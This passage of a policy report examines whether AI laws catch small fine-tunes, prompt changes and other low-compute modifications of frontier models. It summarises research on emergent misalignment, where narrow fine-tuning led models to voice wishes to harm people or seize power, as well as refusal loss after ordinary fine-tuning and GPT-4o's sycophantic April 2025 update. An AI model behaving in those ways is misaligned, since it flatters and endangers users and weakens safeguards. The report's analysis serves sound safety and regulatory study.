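However, a flexible criterion can still be specific. Google explains which version it compares a model with and when, and Meta lists the kinds of tools that could require a new report. Neither company needed to set a compute threshold to do this. The speed of technical change therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's framework has no criterion for California.

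The main objection is that the regulated company decides which updates need a new report. A new report takes time, may delay a release and can reveal unwelcome results, so a developer has reasons to decide that an update was minor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's April revision, calls the revision an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

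Companies don't always follow their own safety policies. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), Drew reported that xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 violated a safety policy the company had published that August. SB 53, which makes a large developer's framework binding, was not yet in force.

Section 22757.12 of SB 53, as enacted, also bans large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks, with the same good-faith exception as for statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic had argued for a ban on lying about compliance because it would give employees a clear violation to report and focus enforcement on deliberate misconduct.

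The ban works best when a framework is precise. If a developer promises to compare every update with the last version it fully assessed, skips the comparison, and then claims to have followed its framework, its records will show that the claim was false. If it has promised only to report "material" changes, it can claim in good faith that an update wasn't material, and an investigator would have to show that this judgement was unreasonable. The ban doesn't require a developer to make the more precise promise, and it doesn't apply to a developer that makes no statement about an update.

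Outside review could make up for some of this. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party checks roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests that frontier developers should publish their test results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on those results. If such an agency could also review decisions not to publish a new report, a developer could still write its own criterion but would no longer have the final say on whether an update met it.

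## How much can a model's behaviour change with little compute?

In its framework, Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after non-material fine-tuning, and the EU's one-third test uses training compute to indicate how much a model has changed. Both approaches work best if a small amount of training has small effects. Researchers have tested this by giving models a little extra training and measuring what changed.

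The amounts are tiny by the standards of the one-third test, which for a simple fine-tune compares numbers of tokens. A model that went through 18 trillion tokens would need 6 trillion more to reach the threshold. Many fine-tuning experiments use about 6,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, that gives:

6,000 × 500 = 3 million tokens

3 million / 18 trillion = 1/6,000,000

This is two million times less than the threshold.

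Each pass through the data takes the same compute, so ten passes would raise the figure to 1/600,000. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It takes about four operations per parameter and token instead of six, because it skips most of the work of updating the frozen weights.

Most of the studies below give the number of examples but not tokens. For those studies, the shares of compute are estimates based on 500 tokens per example, one pass through the data and an original model trained on 18 trillion tokens. Even if these estimates were a hundred times too low, the true shares would still be far below a third.

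### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence concerns propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but some of its answers on unrelated subjects expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't produce it.

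The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still high for a model fine-tuned only to write code.

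The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. The datasets had the same number of questions, so the difference came from their content and not the amount of training. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and a company would find them harder to notice in its data.

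OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares GPT-4o's answers before and after training on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original model suggested freelancing and selling valuables, while the retrained model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in the misaligned versions and is most active when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions reduced them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify something the model had already learned in pre-training, which would explain why so little data is enough.

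Reversing the effect took even less compute. According to OpenAI, training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers back to 0%. On the assumptions above, that training used about 1/300,000,000 of the original compute.

### How reliable is the effect?

Other researchers have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with 5,400 coding examples each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

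Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs. Three other models did so in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were also the only open instruction-tuned models they tested with more than 200 billion parameters, so size may matter.

The training procedure also affected how misaligned the models became. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment after about 1,000 examples, when it had learned at least 93% of the coding task, but it became much more misaligned with further training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI doesn't let customers stop GPT-4o's training partway, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of its default. This removed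 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the compute needed for a given amount of training.

Stopping early worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models in that experiment became misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task. This may be because medical advice is much closer than code to the test questions about harm.

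A larger comparison found even more variation between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They scored each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

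A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship to model size. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

Ministral's high score may partly reflect worse answers rather than a greater tendency to misbehave, because it also lost almost seven points on ability tests. Qwen3.8's low score may understate how much it can change, because LoRA may only partly reach its unusual architecture and other training methods might affect it more. An average can also hide a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception. At that score, a model that gave deceptive answers to 60% of the test questions before training would give them to 77% afterwards.

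Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is robust. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again. Similar differences might also partly explain other repairs that took little compute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that how far the behaviour spreads is related to how close a question is to the training data, as expected from ordinary learning.

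Fine-tuning can therefore cause emergent misalignment, especially in large models, but the experiments are a poor guide to what a typical fine-tune does because most used deliberately bad answers written by other models. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, GPT-4o became broadly misaligned only if it was already slightly misaligned or the training had left it slightly incoherent.

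### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

Most companies that fine-tune a model do so to make it better at a particular job. A common side effect is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on 14,624 pairs of ordinary instructions and answers from one of two popular datasets. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of them than the original had. Five passes through the data would take about 1/500,000 of the compute used to train the original model.

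Fraser and colleagues repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random details of training. In the most extreme case, Meta's model complied with 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A developer that fine-tuned the same model twice on the same data could therefore need to report two different results.

Training Meta's model on its own answers to the training questions made it only slightly less safe, and with one of the datasets its safety improved after the first pass. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the new material in the human-written answers rather than from the process of fine-tuning itself.

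In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of training data. They trained four open models with LoRA for one pass over harmless examples and measured the average refusal rate on seven safety tests. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
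| Code | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| Medical | −23.8 | −15.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Legal | −28.4 | −35.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

Maths training barely affected any of the models. Code training made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B but cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. A developer couldn't have predicted the effect from the subject of the training data alone or from the model alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

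Seth and colleagues also describe two realistic products. One is a clinical assistant they trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. After training, it did as well as before on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer that tested only the assistant's medical knowledge would have missed this drop.

The other product was an assistant for judging credit risk, fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions with about 1/35,000,000 of the compute used to train the original model. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only four points. But fine-tuning worsened the model's already poor handling of prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose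 from 66.7% to 95.8%.

The average effect is smaller across larger groups of models. Across five model families and four ordinary tasks, *SafeGene* (2026) finds that fine-tuning raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 32.2% to 39.9%. Further training can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

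People who want to weaken a model's safeguards on purpose can also do so cheaply, as earlier research reviewed by Fraser and colleagues shows.

Much of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because they take little compute to train and their weights are public. The laws on systemic-risk and frontier models cover far larger models. Developers of those larger models may protect refusals better during post-training, but outsiders can rarely run the same experiments on them.

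### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large developer can miss a change in its model's behaviour, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company saw risks to people's mental health and to users who relied on the model emotionally. By its own count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

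OpenAI had intended to improve the model's personality and helpfulness, as in its earlier GPT-4o updates. It makes these updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This time the adjustments included better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data.

One of OpenAI's changes added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes the combined changes also weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

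The company tested the combined update in several ways before release:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style |

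OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a release, but these mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and did not cover flattery of ordinary users. Managers had to weigh good numbers against the experts' vague unease, and they released the update. The company later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't proactively announce it, and its release notes contained too little information. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

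OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release.

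OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the update used, so outsiders can't calculate it as a share of the original model's compute. The case is better evidence about testing than about compute, because one of the best-resourced developers checked the new version in several ways and still released a model that it withdrew within days.

### Changes without any training

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix also changed the model's behaviour through instructions alone. The company edited the system prompt, a text that the developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. This left the weights unchanged and used no training compute. OpenAI said the edit quickly mitigated much of the update's negative impact, but it gave no measurements. It still restored the old version of the model, so the new instructions evidently didn't solve the whole problem.

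Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues, who showed models examples of bad medical or security advice without training them on it. Between 2% and 17% of the models' answers were then misaligned. Examples of insecure code did not cause misalignment, although training on insecure code does.

### New abilities from small datasets

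A model's capabilities can also improve with little additional compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as giving a model tools, prompting it better or having it choose among several of its own answers. It estimates how much training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most techniques matched the gain from using more than five times as much training compute, and some matched the gain from using more than 20 times as much. The fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

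A fivefold gain would make the imaginary model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, perform as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. But the gain applies only to the kinds of task the technique helps with. A web browser, for example, may help a model answer questions about the news without making it any better at algebra. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's published results rather than running their own experiments.

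A clearer example came later, with reasoning models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students rose from 8 of 30 problems (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). On PhD-level science questions, its score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

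The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, about seven chip-hours. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is:

7 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 10^19 FLOP

If Qwen2.5-32B was originally trained on 18 trillion tokens, that training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tuning used roughly 1/340,000 as much. At $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning would have cost about $21.

Muennighoff and colleagues then raised the competition score to 56.7% without any more training. Whenever the model was about to finish its reasoning, their software removed the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct mistakes. This takes more computation while the model is running.

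The seven chip-hours of training don't include the work of preparing the data. The researchers started with 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write the reasoning for each. They then removed questions that were too easy and chose a varied set from the rest. When they instead picked 1,000 questions at random, the competition score was only 36.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from careful selection and from a stronger model's reasoning.

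Muennighoff and colleagues think the model learned to reason during pre-training and that the 1,000 examples activated this ability. Later work fits that explanation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and that as few as ten have worked in extreme settings.

A small dataset can even improve a model that already reasons well. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,225 difficult problems with the help of other AI models and used them to train a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 1.7 to 9.7 points on six of seven tests and fell slightly on the seventh. The training took about seven and a half days on eight chips, mostly for reinforcement learning. If the original model was trained on at least 18 trillion tokens, this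 was at most about 1/200 of its original training compute. That is much more than *s1* used, but still well below a third.

### Does more compute mean a bigger change?

Sorted by their approximate share of the original compute, the experiments show no obvious pattern:

| Experiment | Examples | Share of original compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o | 120 | 1/300,000,000 | Misaligned answers fell to 0% |
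| Credit-risk assistant | 1,035 | 1/35,000,000 | Refusals on fair-lending prompts fell from 8.3% to 0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code | 6,000 | 1/6,000,000 | Misaligned answers to 6% of the questions chosen in advance |
| Clinical assistant | 8,000 | 1/4,500,000 | Refusals of harmful requests fell by 29.5 points |
| *s1* | 1,000, with long reasoning | 1/340,000 | Competition score rose by 23.3 points |
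| *CHIMERA* | 9,225, plus reinforcement learning | At most 1/200 | Scores changed by −0.3 to +9.7 points |

The results are on different scales, so the table can't show which change was largest. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they show that extra training can be wasted or even harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues used 56 times as much chip time to train on all 59,000 questions as on the selected 1,000. The model trained on the full set scored 53.3% on the competition, compared with 50.0% for the one trained on the smaller set, a difference of one problem.

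Zhu and colleagues also trained their 4-billion-parameter model on three existing datasets, which had between 11 and 34 times as many problems as theirs. The solutions were much shorter, but each dataset still had roughly three to four times as much solution text in total. On the 2024 competition, the model's score fell from 81.6% to between 60% and 62%. The researchers suspect that the problems in those datasets were too easy for a model that was already good at reasoning.

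Large gains in capability tend to take more data or compute. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size as *s1* on 800,000 examples of reasoning, and it scored 72.6% on the competition, against 56.7% for *s1* even with the extra thinking time. DeepSeek's full R1 model, trained with reinforcement learning on millions of samples, scored 79.8%. Cursor used three times the base model's compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into the coding model Composer 2. Small datasets seem to work best for bringing out what a model has already learned, and Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's 800,000.

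## Do the legal tests catch low-compute changes, and who answers for them?

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. Under the EU and state laws, whether anyone must document such a change depends more on who made it and how than on its effects.

### Five changes under three laws

Take the imaginary trillion-parameter model again, which is both a systemic-risk model and a frontier model, and suppose that five things happen to it:

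- The developer carries out June's small fine-tuning, and refusals of dangerous chemistry requests fall from 97% to 80%.
- Another company downloads the weights, which the developer has published, and trains them on 10 billion tokens. Refusals fall by the same amount.
- A company does the same training through the developer's API.
- The developer rewrites the system prompt, or adds September's browser and terminal.
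- Another company trains the downloaded weights on 7 trillion tokens of translated textbooks. The model gets much better at schoolwork in 40 languages, and every safety test gives the same result as before.

The table uses the narrower reading of "frontier developer", under which a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations.

| Change | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own small update | Caught: documentation must stay current (Article 53(1)) and risk assessment is continuous (Article 55(1)) | Unclear: "substantially modified" has no definition (§ 22757.12(c)(1)) | Unclear: same wording (§ 1421(3)) |
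| Another company's small fine-tune of open weights | Unclear: far below a third (guidelines, paragraph 63), but a significant change in systemic risk could still count (paragraph 62) | Missed: the company isn't a frontier developer (§ 22757.11(h)) | Missed: same definition (§ 1420(8)) |
| The same fine-tune through an API | Unclear: depends on who counts as the modifier (guidelines, footnote 12) | Unclear: the developer deploys the new version, but the change may not be substantial (§ 22757.12(c)(1)) | Unclear: same wording (§ 1421(3)) |
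| Developer's new system prompt or tools | Caught if the risk changes materially (Article 55(1)) | Unclear: the "model" itself may not have changed (§ 22757.12(c)(1)) | Unclear: same wording (§ 1421(3)) |
| Another company's large, harmless retraining | Caught: more than a third (guidelines, paragraph 63) | Missed: 4.2 × 10^25 operations, below 10^26 (§ 22757.11(h)) | Missed: same definition (§ 1420(8)) |

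The developer's own update is the simplest case in the EU, because the one-third test applies only to downstream modifiers. The original developer must still keep its documents accurate, and it can't use that test to argue that June's 1/400,000 is too small to require updating its Model Report.

Of the changes made by other companies, the EU rules clearly cover only the textbook training, which was harmless. It used 35% of the original compute, and a significant change in capabilities is enough to make the company a provider, even if the model is no more dangerous. That company would then take on all the systemic-risk duties, while the company that weakened the refusals might have none.

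Neither company would have to publish anything in California or New York. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer probably counts as the modifier. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, also leaves the model duties with the original provider if the customer's fine-tuning is modest and uses well below a third of the original training compute. This makes sense because the developer can inspect the training data, repeat its tests on the new version and switch that version off. If the Commission treated the customer as the modifier, the outcome would be as uncertain as it is for open-weight models.

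System prompts and tools raise a different problem, because the law has to separate a model from the product around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in laws, standards and research. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system also includes other components, such as an interface. By that definition, a company that gives someone else's model access to a terminal has built a system and hasn't modified the model. The definition would also help a California developer argue that it needn't report September's tools, but it wouldn't help a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, which expressly covers new tools.

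A court can still hold the maker of a system responsible for what the system does. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had built around the model led it to produce the material.

### Why use a share of compute?

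The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies have to work out whether they are providers. A company can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, so it learns about its duties while it can still change its plans. If the test depended on how much the model had improved, the company would have to train the model before finding out whether the duties applied.

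A high threshold also spares small firms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. At that rate, a modification using a third as much compute would cost about $33 million, which few small companies could afford.

Defenders can add that the figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a company as a provider if its small fine-tune proved dangerous. This safeguard is fairly weak in practice, because a company far below the threshold has little reason to notify anyone and the Commission would have to find the model itself. The company could also cite the Commission's General FAQ, which is worded more absolutely.

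The remaining defence is that smaller changes are the original provider's responsibility. The European Commission doesn't state this explicitly, but it holds that the original provider can't foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should cover them in its own risk assessment.

### Can a provider foresee changes to open weights?

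A developer that publishes its weights can be fairly sure that someone will train the refusals away. Before release, it can remove the refusals from a copy and measure how much dangerous help that copy gives. If the copy gives very little, later fine-tunes that only weaken refusals are less worrying, and one assessment has covered thousands of them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, recommend a duty of this kind, under which original developers would have to consider how others might modify a model, identify which modifications are likely to create unacceptable risk, and add safeguards where feasible.

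Other changes are much harder to predict, because the developer doesn't know what data other people will collect or which training methods they will invent. The developer of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, might not have guessed that training it on 1,000 worked examples would nearly double its score in a mathematics competition.

Even a correct prediction has limited use after an open model is released. A developer that offers its model through an API can monitor what customers train on, block a dataset or revoke a customer's access. Williams and colleagues consider many such measures impractical for open models. The European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, and the provider can correct its own documents, but neither step removes or changes the copies people have already downloaded or modified.

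Contracts help mainly with commercial models. Orrick suggests licences that restrict fine-tuning, make the customer pay any fines the provider incurs because of the customer's breaches, and specify that a customer who releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. These terms can determine who pays, but they don't bind the Commission when it decides who the provider is.

Open-source licences leave little room for these terms. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence is free and open-source only if anyone can alter the model without payment or other restrictions. A provider whose licence doesn't meet this condition loses its exemption from the technical documentation. The licence may include proportionate safety terms on use, such as a ban on dangerous uses, but a ban on certain kinds of fine-tuning would put the exemption at risk. This matters less for a systemic-risk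 model, whose provider can't claim the exemption.

The original provider can therefore assess the most predictable changes to open weights before release, but it can't track what happens to the weights afterwards. The Commission's division of responsibility leaves a gap for later versions.

### The case against compute shares

Critics object mainly that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the internet forum 4chan. The original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and may not know about it. If the organisation isn't a provider either, nobody has to evaluate the resulting "hate bot", because the Act's rules on high-risk systems don't cover an ordinary chatbot. They conclude that at least some fine-tuning must make an organisation a provider. The Commission's "significant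 change" standard allows that result, but the one-third figure suggests that low-compute fine-tuning wouldn't qualify.

A company can also plan its training to stay below a numerical threshold. For the imaginary model, training on 6.6 trillion tokens stays below the threshold and training on 6.7 trillion exceeds it, though the two models would be nearly identical. A company might also divide the training into several runs.

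Some changes involve no training. Hacker and Holweg's examples are filters, system prompts and retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. A compute threshold can't distinguish a retrieval system that searches a company's holiday policy from one that searches a nuclear regulator's files.

### Getting more capability from less training

Pistillo and Villalobos analyse ways to make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. They focus mainly on the thresholds that determine which models the law covers, such as 10^25 FLOP, rather than on who becomes a provider after a modification.

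One loophole is to train a model just below a compute threshold and then fine-tune it heavily. A US executive order, since revoked, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. The EU, California and New York all count later training, so a developer can't use this loophole there with its own model.

Their proposed remedy is still useful for comparison because, unlike the Commission, they derive their percentage from data. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments, which relates training compute C to a model's loss (its prediction error):

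loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

Loss measurements vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% fall, which is unlikely to be chance. The compute must then grow by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 14.4% increase in compute is therefore the smallest that detectably improves general capability. They round this to 15% and recommend counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds that share, whether in one run or several combined. By the same formula, one third more compute would reduce loss by about 4%.

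Lowering the EU's threshold for modifiers from a third to 15% would deal with split training runs if the 15% also applied to their total. It wouldn't catch the small fine-tune, because 15% for the imaginary model is 3 trillion tokens, 300 times what the company used. The formula also concerns general prediction, so it can't show how much training it takes to weaken refusals. Even capabilities can change with far less than 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

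They also estimate how much training compute developers can save in other ways:

- By distillation and similar reuse of existing models, up to about ten times. Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the count accordingly, so a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold.
- By enlarging an existing model and continuing its training, between 20% and 76%.
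- By using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model runs, about 100 times. For maths and coding, even larger increases can save 1,000 to 10,000 times.

The distillation loophole is still open in both the EU and New York. But a fixed adjustment to close it would be crude, because compute savings vary widely. One distilled model in Pistillo and Villalobos's survey took 50 times less compute than its parent, and they acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure savings.

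### What else could trigger a modifier's duties?

Williams and colleagues want a trigger that is a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. They compare many candidates:

| Possible trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifying company | Easy to measure | Poor proxy for risk |
| Control over the weights | Targets companies better able to reduce risk | Misses fine-tuning through an API |
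| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; companies can stop just below the limit |
| Compute used for the modification | Easy to measure; targets companies with resources | Misses low-compute changes; companies can stop just below the limit |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More precise than the type of change | Misses small datasets and changes without fine-tuning |
| Type of modification, such as altering safeguards | Fairly good proxy for some risks | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques may escape it |
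| Type of data, such as data on biological weapons | Targets training that is more likely to be dangerous | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Gain in capability | Good proxy for some risks | Needs tests after the modification |
| Increase in running cost | Good proxy for some risks | Applies only to some modifications |
| How the company releases the model | May help predict harm | Misses risky models with other kinds of release |
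| Size or training compute of the original model | May be a good proxy for risk | Ignores the modification |
| Extra training compute that would give the same gain | Puts improvements on a single scale | Hard to measure and interpret |
| What the original developer permits | Easy to measure | Encourages developers to forbid modifications |
| Whether the original developer can monitor modifications | Rewards the choice of a model with controls | May seem unfair to open models |

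The easiest triggers to measure tend to be the worst indicators of risk, so Williams and colleagues don't rely on any one of them. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for original developers to address likely modifications. Regulators would monitor harm from modified models and impose duties on modifiers only if those measures proved inadequate.

They also sketch how such duties could work. A modifier would be covered only if the law already covered the original model. The modifier would also need either to have intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or to have another reason to believe that its change could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much greater ability at tasks in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities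 and show that its version was safe enough or that it had reduced the risk.

For the compute criterion, they suggest starting "very high", for example at 10% of the threshold at which the law covers the original model. For the EU, that would be 10^24 FLOP, one-fortieth of what the one-third test allows for the imaginary model.

This approach would catch a company that deliberately removed refusals with a few thousand examples. It might miss one that weakened them by accident, since that company wouldn't know. If a company trained a clinical assistant like Seth and colleagues' and tested only its medical knowledge, it could truthfully say that it hadn't noticed the drop in refusals. A company that ran more tests would be more likely to acquire duties. The original developer could solve this by warning everyone that fine-tuning may weaken refusals, but if the warning counted as a reason to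 expect unacceptable risk, the duties would apply to almost every modifier.

### Sorting modifications by type

Hacker and Holweg wrote in response to the Commission's April 2025 draft. They would keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works through whom the change could affect and what harm it could do. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider regardless of compute. They apply this test to common types of modification:

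| Modification | Usual classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or custom chatbot | Insubstantial | Instructions to deceive people or produce hate speech |
| Retrieval from documents | Insubstantial | Very dangerous sources, such as nuclear safety data |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased or risky data, or signs of misalignment |
| Large-scale fine-tuning | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risk hasn't changed |
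| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Tests showing that the risk profile is stable |
| Changing the weights to remove safeguards | Substantial | Compelling measures to reduce the risk |
| Distillation | New model | Not specified |

This fits the evidence better than compute alone, because the content of a small dataset can matter more than its size. But data that looks safe can still cause problems. Hacker and Holweg expect that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data will generally raise no major concerns, yet training on harmless code made one small model refuse far fewer harmful requests. A scan of the dataset and the intended use would probably have missed this, so the company would have had to test the model to find the drop in refusals.

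Hacker and Holweg would also replace the current rule that a company modifying a model has either a provider's full duties or none. If the modification were substantial, the company that fine-tuned the open weights would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. If it were minor, the company would have to document the change and analyse the consequences internally, but would not have to test the model before release.

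### Who pays if a modified model does harm?

A modifier without duties under the AI Act can still be liable in court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, expressly covers software. It treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also be a new manufacturer under the directive.

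The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. Victims of discrimination, defamation and most other harm depend on national law, which generally requires companies to take reasonable care whether or not they are providers.

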